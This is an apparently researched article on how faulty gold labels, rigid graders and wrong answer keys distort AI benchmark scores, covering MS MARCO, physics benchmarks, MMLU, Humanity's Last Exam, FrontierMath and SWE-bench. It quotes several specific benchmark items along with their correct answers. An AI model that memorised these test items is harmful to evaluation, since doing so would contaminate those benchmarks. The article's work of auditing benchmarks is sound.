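These cases include both missing labels and differences in wording, which affect the score differently. In one ADE sentence, the gold label gives a drug as "hdmtx", short for high-dose methotrexate, and GPT-3 wrote "methotrexate". The grader counts this as two errors, a false positive for the model's version and a false negative for the gold version. When the model finds a relation that the annotators left out, such as the one between clozapine and agranulocytosis, the grader counts only a false positive.

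Suppose a model outputs 100 relations, the gold list also has 100, and 60 match exactly. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.60. Human reviewers check the 40 false positives and find that 20 are valid. Twelve of these are gold relations worded differently, so they also remove 12 of the 40 false negatives. The other eight are missing from the gold list, and adding them brings the number of correct relations to 108.

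| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/100 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After human review | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/108 = 0.74 | 0.77 |

The corrected recall may still be too high. If the text contained 20 more relations that neither the annotators nor the model found, true recall would be 80/128, or 0.63. Reviewing the model's errors would not reveal these relations, so someone would have to reread the full texts to find them.

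The workers' verdicts are sometimes doubtful too. They accepted an output that listed Europe as the country to which Turkey belongs. In another case, about the US ambassador Vernon Walters, the gold label was that he lived in the United States, and GPT-3's output was that he worked for it. Wadhwa and colleagues reasonably accept GPT-3's relation, but they also argue that the gold label must be wrong because a diplomat sent to another country cannot live at home. Walters was ambassador to the United Nations in New York, so he could have lived in the United States.

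Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 roughly equals the best fully trained systems. It scored 82.66 on ADE against 82.21 for REBEL, an earlier system, and 76.53 against 75.44 on CoNLL. But they adjusted the language models' scores for the human judgements and describe no such adjustment for the earlier systems. They suggest that strict matching may suit smaller trained models, which learn to write in the standard format. Learning the format would protect a model from penalties for wording, but it would still be penalised for finding relations that annotators had missed. Even after Flan-T5 was trained on the *New York Times* data, more than a third of the outputs counted as false positives were valid. The same adjustment might raise REBEL's scores by more than the roughly one point or less that separates it from GPT-3.

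Evaluators can check each output against the source text instead of a gold list. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *GENRES*, had GPT-3.5 extract any relations it could find in *New York Times* passages, without a fixed list of relation types. Its precision against the gold labels was 0.0%, but a model used as a fact-checker judged 84.0% of its relations to be supported by the text. The gold labels scored about the same on this check, at 84.1%. Some of them treat the mining company Barrick Gold as a person who lived in Toronto. However, support from the text is an easier standard than usefulness, because a system can meet it by listing trivial facts or by stating the same marriage twice, once for each spouse. Jiang and colleagues therefore score repetition and completeness separately.

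### How many apparent errors are real

The share of false positives that are actually valid varies widely between tasks. It was at the high end in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (Vedula, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested small models on medical records. Two medical students on the team reviewed samples of the errors and found that 63% of the false positives for medications, 73% for diseases and 82% for symptoms were correct. Only 2% to 21% of the false negatives were labelling mistakes. The models' reported precision was therefore probably much too low, while most of the misses counted against their recall were real.

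By contrast, a biomedical audit found that only 17.3% of a system's apparent false positives were missing gold labels. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of language models that labels passages with biological processes, including ones that a passage only implies. They reviewed the pipeline's 104 apparent false positives on 20 passages with 37 gold labels, and counted a gold label as missing if the passage stated or clearly implied the process.

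| What the review found | Share of the 104 |
|---|---|
| Missing gold label | 17.3% |
| Broad process inferred from one observation or outcome | 29.8% |
| Conclusion that needs unstated steps | 26.9% |
| Association with a keyword, such as "testis" with gonad development | 10.6% |
| Right branch of the classification, wrong level of detail | 10.6% |
| Unrelated kind of process | 4.8% |

The pipeline really was over-interpreting the passages, and its precision would still have been low with a more complete gold list. But even this small share of missing labels affects the score substantially, because the pipeline made so many apparent errors. Its precision on a larger sample of 500 passages was 20.2%. If 17.3% of the remaining 79.8% were valid there too, precision would be 34%. A system with 80% precision would gain only ten points even if half of its false positives were valid.

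The share of valid items also depends on how strict the reviewers are. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tests whether models can find unstated weaknesses in scientific papers, a task for which nobody could write a complete list. The people who built the system reviewed 100 unmatched outputs and judged that 67 were not strictly errors. Of these, 40 named a real weakness more specifically than the gold list did, and 27 were "plausibly valid", a looser standard than Liu and colleagues used.

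Incomplete labels can also make a good model judge look unreliable. For *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer, labeled each answer by whether it adopted the claim, and asked model judges to flag any error. Some judges flagged answers that had avoided the claim, which looked like false alarms. People reviewed 25 of these cases and found another error in 22 of the answers. In two more cases the label was wrong, and one case was unclear.

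### One gold passage per search query

Search engines can return hundreds of acceptable results for one query, but some benchmarks label only one. Microsoft's MS MARCO contains 8.8 million passages from web pages and real queries from the Bing search engine. Of the 6,980 queries in its development set, 94% have a single gold passage. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) explains that an assessor saw ten candidate passages for a query and marked one that contained an answer, or occasionally several. Assessors do not seem to have been told to mark the best passage, or every good one.

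The MS MARCO leaderboard scores systems by mean reciprocal rank. Each query scores 1/k, where k is the gold passage's position in the system's results, or 0 if the gold passage is below the top ten, and these scores are averaged over all queries. A system that puts a better passage first and the gold passage second therefore scores only 1/2 on that query.

Researchers had already noticed that some good passages had no label. The developers of RocketQA, which led the leaderboard in early 2021, read top-ranked passages that had no label and judged 70% of them relevant. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested for the problem on all 6,980 queries, using a ranking system that was then only 30th on the leaderboard. Crowd workers saw a query with two passages, in random order, and chose the one that answered it better.

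On 5,112 queries, the system's top passage differed from the gold passage. Workers preferred the system's passage 2,996 times (59%) and the gold passage 2,116 times (41%). On the other 1,868 queries, the system had put the gold passage first, so workers compared the gold passage with the system's second choice. They preferred the gold passage 1,228 times (66%).

Arabzadeh and colleagues called the system "better than perfect". A perfect ranker on this benchmark would always put the gold passage first and score 1. It would return the same top result as the real system on 1,868 queries, and on the rest people would prefer the real system's result more often than not.

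The workers' judgements were noisy. If the gold passage was better in all 1,868 control comparisons, workers chose wrongly about a third of the time. But random errors pull a result towards an even split, so they would shrink a preference, not create one. If both error rates were one third, the formula for measured accuracy implies that the true preference share was about 76%, compared with the observed 59%. That estimate is probably too high, because the second passage must have been better in some of the control comparisons, which would make the real error rate lower.

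Most of the gold passages that lost were not wrong. For a query about the steps of a waltz, the gold passage lists the leader's steps and refers to a diagram the reader cannot see. Workers preferred a passage that explains the basic box step in full. An assessor judging each passage alone could have accepted both. The scoring rule is at fault because it treats one adequate answer as the best answer.

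### Re-ranking the leaderboard

To test whether better labels would change the ranking, Arabzadeh and colleagues obtained the results of 16 leaderboard entries. For 500 queries, they pooled the top passages of the stronger entries with the gold passage. Workers compared every pair in each pool, 4,210 comparisons in all, and the passage with the most wins became the new gold label. On 46 queries, three passages beat one another in a cycle (A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A), and all three became gold labels. The table shows some entries' mean reciprocal rank on these 500 queries.

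| Entry (leaderboard place) | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking under the original labels | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| A (3rd) | 0.401 | 0.507 |
| B (4th) | 0.395 | 0.564 |
| C (5th) | 0.388 | 0.583 |
| F (11th) | 0.370 | 0.570 |
| I (30th) | 0.354 | 0.546 |
| L (86th) | 0.278 | 0.467 |

Entry A fell from first to seventh among the 16, behind an entry that had placed 30th on the leaderboard. The weakest entries stayed near the bottom, so the two rankings still had a Kendall's tau of 0.65. Scores based on the original labels separated weak systems from strong ones but were a poor guide to the order among the strong ones.

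The new scores are biased towards the entries that supplied passages, since a new label is usually some entry's own top result. This bias exaggerates the fall of the "perfect" ranking to 0.332. Arabzadeh and colleagues checked for it by removing the passages that only entry L had contributed, because L's relative position had improved noticeably, and L still improved. The labels are also uncertain, because workers judged each pair only once and may have been wrong up to a third of the time. The evidence that the old order is unreliable is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact new order.

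They propose keeping a benchmark's labels open to revision. When a new system ranks an unjudged passage first, people compare it with the best answer known so far, and the winner becomes the gold label. This needs far fewer judgements than the traditional method, in which assessors grade the top results of every system one by one. At the error rates above, though, relying on a single comparison would often replace a better passage with a worse one. Old systems would also need rescoring after every label change.

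### Filling in the missing labels

More recent work has mostly used language models to add labels in bulk. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o re-labelled the top 50 documents for each query in two Chinese medical benchmarks. GPT-4o found about 9 relevant documents per query in one benchmark and 20 in the other, compared with about one in the original labels, and rejected roughly a third of those original labels. These are a model's judgements, so some of the extra documents may only resemble relevant ones. *ARHN* (2026) explains that missing labels also affect training, because developers train search models to push unlabelled passages away from the query, including passages that answer it.

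Adding labels can also lower scores. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) had language models debate which unlabelled passages were relevant, then re-scored 25 search systems. All 25 improved on Hit@10, which measures whether at least one relevant passage is in the top ten. Most got worse on nDCG@10, except on MS MARCO, where scores rose consistently. nDCG@10 gives each relevant passage in the top ten a credit that shrinks with its rank, then divides the total by what an ideal ranking would get. Suppose a query has two relevant passages but only one is labelled, and the system ranks that one first and leaves the other out of its top ten. The system scores 1 because the labels hide the omission. Once the second passage is labelled, an ideal ranking's total is 1 + 1/log₂3, or 1.63, so the system's score drops to 1/1.63, or 0.61.

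The effect on scores depends on whether the benchmark treats the new items as additional items to find or as substitutes for the old ones. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) treats them as substitutes. It tests systems that choose software tools for an AI model to use. Several tools may do the same job, but the original benchmark accepted only one combination. Giving credit for any equivalent combination raised the nDCG@10 scores of all eight systems by 4.6 to 8.5 points.

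Careful annotation can prevent much of the problem. For *MRMR* (2025), a search benchmark with text and images, annotators looked for related queries and checked each query's documents against the other related queries. People then audited top-ranked documents from the best system and found that 2.5% were relevant but unlabelled in one group of tasks and 3.3% in another. *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory protocols, reports a similar check of the top ten results from 19 systems on 300 queries, in which only 1.86% of the newly judged paragraphs were relevant.

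Such percentages are shares of the documents that people checked, not of all relevant documents. If 19 systems retrieved 50 new paragraphs for a query, 1.86% of them would be about one missed paragraph. That would double the gold list for a query with only one gold paragraph but would hardly matter for a query with 20.

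## Wrong answer keys and rigid graders in mathematics and science exams

An exam question in mathematics or physics usually has a single answer, so models are rarely marked wrong because the answer key lists only some of the correct answers. A model marked wrong may have made a mistake, or it may have written the right answer in a form the grader does not recognise, such as 1/√2 for √2/2. The question itself may also be faulty, because its gold label (in an exam, the answer key) is wrong or because the text leaves out something a solver needs. Telling these apart usually takes someone who can solve the problem, and few people can do that for the hardest exams.

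### Physicists re-grade six benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a September 2026 paper by a team led from Yale University, applied this three-way split to physics. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics contain exercises and competition-style problems. The other three consist of original questions written by experts. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test of expert knowledge. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt contains research-level challenges.

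Reviewers first checked the question and its gold label. If either was defective, they recorded a benchmark error. If both were sound, they checked the model's final answer, allowing for equivalent formulas and other conventions. They recorded a grader error if the answer was right and a model error if it was wrong. A benchmark error is therefore not evidence against the model, but it also does not show that the model would have solved a sound version of the question.

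On four of the benchmarks, reviewers reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed every question in the chosen set, regardless of how the model had answered.

| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
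| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| All | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

Only 6% of the 308 cases were model errors. That total combines rejected answers with 51 faulty questions from CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, some of which the model may have answered correctly. On the other four benchmarks, where every case was a rejected answer, reviewers attributed 143 of the 250 cases (57%) to benchmark errors, 95 (38%) to the grader and 12 (5%) to the model.

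Some faults are easy to see. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. The gold label was −√2, but 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio cannot be either. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's flight time but gives neither a distance nor a speed. Other faults take an expert to spot. A CritPt challenge asks for the energy of a lattice of interacting spins without specifying which of two standard definitions of spin to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

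Two reviewers judged 196 of the 250 rejected answers and agreed on the label for 140 of them (71%). A third reviewer settled the other 56. That is modest agreement, but in 34 of the disputes the choice was between a benchmark error and a grader error, neither of which counts against the model. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if all 22 were counted as model errors, such errors would make up at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%. Reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, and its influence is harder to measure. It could have swayed both reviewers of a question in the same direction, and their agreement would not reveal this.

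### The same formula in another form

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls sit on a smooth surface with a rope around them and a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the grader gave it a score of zero, even though the answer equals the gold label, (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6P/18, or about 0.136P.

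PHYBench's grader is meant to give partial credit for nearly correct formulas by using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one expression into another. PRISM-Physics also grades by rule, and it gave no credit for a four-part answer about a diver slowing down in water, although the reviewer noted that the model's response and the gold label were "identical." They differed only in notation, such as bx/m instead of (b/m)x in an exponent.

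If every answer the graders accepted was correct, the audit's counts give a rough false rejection rate for each grader. PHYBench's grader accepted 44 answers and wrongly rejected 40, a rate of 40/84, or 48%. The PRISM-Physics grader accepted 26 and wrongly rejected 48, a rate of 65%. The rate is about 4% on UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, where a model judge takes part in the grading. Some of this difference arises because the benchmarks ask for different kinds of answers, but it is too large for that to be the main explanation.

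A better rule checks whether two formulas are mathematically equal. UGPhysics starts with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. Such a program can parse both answers, subtract one from the other and try to simplify the result to zero. This can fail if the program parses the notation incorrectly. The simplification can also fail, because no procedure can decide equality for every expression built from the usual functions. A grader can also substitute numbers for the variables and compare the results. That catches most equivalent forms but requires a tolerance, and a grader with a loose tolerance accepts some wrong answers. For example, a grader that allows an error of 0.1% would accept 22/7 when the exact answer is π.

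Mathematics graders can also reject correct answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" when the gold label is "4". The physics audit cites two 2026 studies of such graders. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang et al.) found that widely used rule-based checkers reject many equivalent answers. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef et al.) traced errors in symbolic graders to how they handle units and the representation of numbers.

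Model judges recognise more equivalent forms, but the remaining cases can be debatable. An HLE-Physics question asks for the force between the ends of a stretched polymer. The model's formula had an extra exponential factor, which tends to 1 for small extensions, and a minus sign to show attraction. The reviewer counted it as correct because the question concerns small extensions and the sign is a convention. A strict judge comparing only the two formulas would have had some reason to reject it.

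### How much of the rise is real

After the audit, the team retested the models on the questions it had kept or repaired. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose sharply on the three expert-written benchmarks. Each score is an average over four attempts per question, except the earlier CritPt score, which is an average over five.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
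| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On HLE-Physics, the team dropped 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. The model had failed all 86 throughout the run used to select questions for review. It averaged about 95.5 correct answers before the audit, and dividing that by the remaining 116 questions gives 82.3%, higher than the reported 78.7%. The smaller denominator can therefore account for the entire rise in the score.

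Dropping faulty questions is legitimate because they should not count against a model, but the new score covers only the 116 questions that remain. The team acknowledges that the two scores cover different sets of questions. It says that in many cases the model had solved an excluded question correctly and lost credit because the gold label was wrong, so the excluded questions are not simply the ones it fails. That is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how many such cases there were. If the model could solve none of the 86 excluded questions if they were corrected, its score on all 202 would be about 45%. If it could solve half, the score would be 66%. It would have to solve 68 to match the reported score.

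CMT-Benchmark is better evidence because reviewers checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one, and the team used the same grader before and after. Dropping one question can raise the score by little more than a point. The model went from about 30.5 correct answers out of 50 to about 43 out of 49, so almost all of the 26-point rise came from the repairs.

Repairs can change what a question tests. One question lists four statements about the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. The gold label was "a, c". GPT-5.6 Sol answered "a, b", correctly leaving out (c), which was false as originally written. The reviewer then specified a one-dimensional chain and made statements (b) and (c) more precise, which changed the correct answer to "a, b, c". The model gave that answer to the repaired question. The team says its repairs clarify questions without simplifying the intended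 task, but acknowledges that they involve judgement and that the scores may not be strictly comparable here either.

CMT-Benchmark also shows that reviewing only failures can miss faulty questions. Reviewers considered only 20 of its 50 questions sound, yet the model had been marked right on about 30. At least ten of those accepted answers, or a third, were therefore to questions that reviewers called faulty. In most cases the answer could still be right, since a solver can often guess a missing assumption. On HLE-Physics, nobody reviewed the 104 questions where the grader had accepted the model's answer. If a third of those were also faulty, and the team had dropped them along with the 86, the model's score would be about 69%, ten points lower than reported.

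CritPt had the largest rise, and most of it came before anyone repaired a question. The earlier score of 32.3% is from Artificial Analysis, which tested all 70 challenges. The Yale-led team had experts to review only 56 of them. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves. With their answers and a different judge, the model scored 82.6% on the original wording. Leaving out 14 challenges explains only a small part of the rise, because even if the model had failed all of them, its earlier score on the other 56 would have been only 40%.

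The remaining 42 points must come from differences in the answers, the judge or the way the model was run. The team attributes most of the gap to evaluation, which fits the errors it found in PHYBench's grader. But it lacked the earlier test's marks for individual questions, so it could not check whether the official grader had rejected correct answers. Tool access may also have differed, because the team ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding environment. Separate work by Anthropic supports the team's explanation. Anthropic's experts corrected 31 of the problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected set, though with a different judge and different corrections.

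Some real mistakes remained. GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 questions across the six corrected benchmarks. In several, the model did the physics correctly but answered a slightly different question. One problem required the sum of the "symmetry factors" of three particle diagrams. In all four attempts, the model found the factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals. Some physicists call the reciprocal the symmetry factor, so marking these answers wrong is debatable. In another problem, the model treated the fragments of an exploding projectile as if they all landed at the same moment.

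### Re-checking MMLU

Multiple-choice exams are more vulnerable to errors in the answer key than to errors in grading, because the output is a single letter. MMLU, for years one of the most widely used tests of language models, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) created MMLU-Redux by having 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all.

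The experts checked, in a fixed order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether it was the option in the key. Where possible, they looked up the original source. They found errors in more than 9% of the questions they checked. The estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%, because the sample gave every subject the same weight even though subjects differ in size.

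Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions, by far the highest rate of any subject they checked. About a third of the virology questions had a wrong answer in the key. Many of these were easy questions, which suggests that the answers were copied incorrectly from a textbook's website. One key lists sending in American and European army teams as the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks. In formal logic, a key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the brackets make no difference. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing from the question. On the five subjects where Gema and colleagues measured agreement about whether a question had an error, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.0.

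They also report large changes in ranking, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moving from 16th place to first on virology after they removed the faulty questions. But only 43 virology questions remained, so each is worth more than two percentage points and a few answers can change a model's rank considerably. They also report that GPT-4 scored 0.91 on all 100 questions about human sexuality and 0.43 on the sound ones alone, but these figures cannot both be right. With nine wrong answers, GPT-4 could score 0.43 only if no more than 15 questions remained, and 43 remained even in virology.

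Wrong keys also cause some wrong answers to be marked correct. In most subjects, models did worse on the faulty questions, but in formal logic and professional law they did as well or better on them. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised these questions and their keys during training. This is plausible for logic, where many of the keys are incorrect. The law results can be explained without memorisation, because some of the faulty questions do not specify a country, and a model that assumes American law will often match the key.

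Expert checking is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to find bad keys automatically. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They looked for questions on which all twelve models chose the same answer and it differed from the key, and found 69. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and six remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the errors, and the other 29 were new.

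In one of the disputed questions, an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both US net exports and GDP fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

A unanimous objection from the twelve models was thus a reliable sign of a wrong key, correct at least 91% of the time, but relying on it alone would have missed 60% of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously opposed the original key on only 34 of those.

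The signal is also likely to be less reliable on harder material or with weaker models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which a language model's eight answers all agreed. On three exams, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were marked wrong, compared with 79% on MedXpertQA, a much harder exam. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the answer keys. But when the researchers showed the model evidence against its answer, it abandoned answers marked wrong several times as often as those marked right, so at least some of the errors were probably the model's. Reviewers can use agreement among models to choose which questions to check, but someone still has to work out the correct answers.

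### Exams built to defeat models

A benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail will also collect wrong answer keys. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium built Humanity's Last Exam this way, as they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and the system rejected any question the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, and 2,500 of these made up the public exam. The best questions won prizes of up to $5,000.

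A model that solves a problem correctly will disagree with a wrong key, so a question with a wrong key nearly always passes a filter that keeps only questions models are marked wrong on. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 5% had wrong keys. Almost all of those 3,500 questions would pass, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 that remained. The real number of separate questions was probably lower, since authors could revise a question and try again. Catching the wrong keys then depends on the human reviewers, who in the first round did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

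In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, used its own software and human experts to check the chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only questions, plus or minus 3.7 points. It blamed this on the incentive to write questions that models fail. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of atoms of this element, and calculations suggest that it would be a solid, not a gas.

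Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) replied in a revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They reported their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, and considered this rate normal for difficult expert material. They added that the figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they described as close to FutureHouse's method. That is close to the low end of FutureHouse's range of about 25% to 33%. The two sides therefore largely agree on how often an expert will object to an answer, and differ mainly on how many objections it takes to call the answer wrong.

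Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced a more extensive revision in *HLE-Verified*. They checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by leading models, and a final decision by their own specialists. They passed 641 questions unchanged, revised 1,170 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the faults were in the worked solutions, which do not affect a model's score, so these counts do not show that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

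The change in scores gives a better idea of how many faults mattered. Seven models gained 7 to 10 points on average across the exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the problem or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other questions stayed about the same, these seriously faulty questions made up roughly a quarter of the exam, which is close to the FutureHouse figure. The results may be somewhat biased towards the models, since their answers helped to identify suspect questions and suggest repairs. Some of the researchers also work on Qwen, Alibaba's own family of models.

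FrontierMath shows that careful vetting and an exact answer format do not prevent errors. The research group Epoch AI built this benchmark from original problems that take mathematicians hours or days to solve. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, which leaves little room for disputes over notation. In June 2026, Epoch nevertheless announced errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems out of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal.

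### Which models gain from a correction

If every model fails a faulty question, removing it raises all their scores without changing their ranking. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined this with twelve models on medical exams. All twelve missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It made the same judgement about 60 of the 445 questions that divided the four leading models, the ones that can affect a close ranking. Removing all 125 did not change the order of the twelve models. A model rather than a doctor made these judgements, but the result matches Epoch's experience with FrontierMath. The June revision raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of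 Epoch's announcement.

Rigid graders are more likely to change how models rank, because models differ in how they write formulas. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was last of three leading models before the audit, with 26.5% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46.5%. Afterwards it was first, with 90.2% to Gemini's 89.9%. The original 20-point gap had little to do with the models' ability in physics. The new order at the top isn't meaningful either, since 0.3 points is negligible on 87 questions.

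The way a team selects questions for review can also favour one model. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 47.0% before the audit. Afterwards GPT-5.6 Sol led by three points. But the team had dropped only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in the selection run. Fable 5 lost any credit it had received on those questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol had received little. Fable 5's average fell from about 95 correct answers to 88, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 95.5 to 91. Part of the new lead may therefore come from the selection.

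Correcting a benchmark's labels can lower a model's ranking if the model learned from labels with the same errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum and colleagues found label errors in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the data set, in data sets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. With corrected labels, some language models scored higher, but a model fine-tuned for the task fell from second best to second worst. It had probably learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes, which were marked correct under the original labels.

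## Program tests as gold labels in software benchmarks

Software benchmarks grade a model's code by running tests, which are short programs that feed the code chosen inputs and check the results. Comparing the code with a stored solution would work poorly, because two programmers who fix the same bug rarely write the same lines. The tests serve as the gold label, and like any gold label, they can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones.

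### How SWE-bench marks a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch, without access to the tests used to grade the patch.

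OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests that grade the patch, which must pass every test in both. Tests in the first set fail on the old code. Those in the second set already pass, and they check that the patch doesn't break one thing while fixing another.

The developers wrote the first set of tests for the same pull request (a proposed change to a project) as their own fix. They wanted to confirm that this fix worked and had no reason to allow for others. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue describes a function that ignores a setting called "copy". The developers chose to retire the setting, and the test passes only if the code gives a warning in their exact words, including two version numbers. A patch that made the setting work would fail, as would one that retired it with a differently worded warning.

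### The 2024 screening

OpenAI uses coding scores as evidence in deployment and safety decisions, so inaccurate scores can lead it to underestimate or overestimate a dangerous ability. In 2024 the company had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3 on either question. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks were too vague and 61.1% had unfair tests. Counting a few other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and used 500 of the remainder to create SWE-bench Verified.

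These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a single objection was enough to discard a task. If each of the three developers wrongly objected to 10% of the sound tasks, independently of the others, 27% of the sound tasks would be discarded. OpenAI accepted losing some sound tasks to be surer of the ones it kept.

GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Its score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from a shift towards easy tasks. If GPT-4o had failed every discarded task, its score would have tripled to about 50%, because only 31.7% of the original tasks were kept. Since it scored 33.2%, it must have passed roughly 8% of the discarded tasks, so they were hard to pass but not all impossible.

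### Narrow tests and wide tests

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

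| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of how the developers wrote their fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the task does not describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a test too narrow to accept every correct solution. The issue is a request for pyreverse, Pylint's program for drawing class diagrams, to read type hints and show them in the diagrams. Type hints are notes in which programmers say what kind of value a variable holds. The developers put part of this work into a new function named `get_annotation`, which their test file imports at the start, but that name does not appear in the issue. If a model writes the same logic under another name, or adds it to an existing function, it fails the task even if the diagrams come out right, because the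 test file stops with an import error before any of its tests run.

An example of a wide test comes from SymPy, the algebra program that some physics graders use to compare formulas. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of zero, so 0 is an answer. A model can fix this with one extra check. But the developers' pull request resolved three issues, and its changes included extending the function to values of p that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, although the task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

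### How much of the benchmark is faulty

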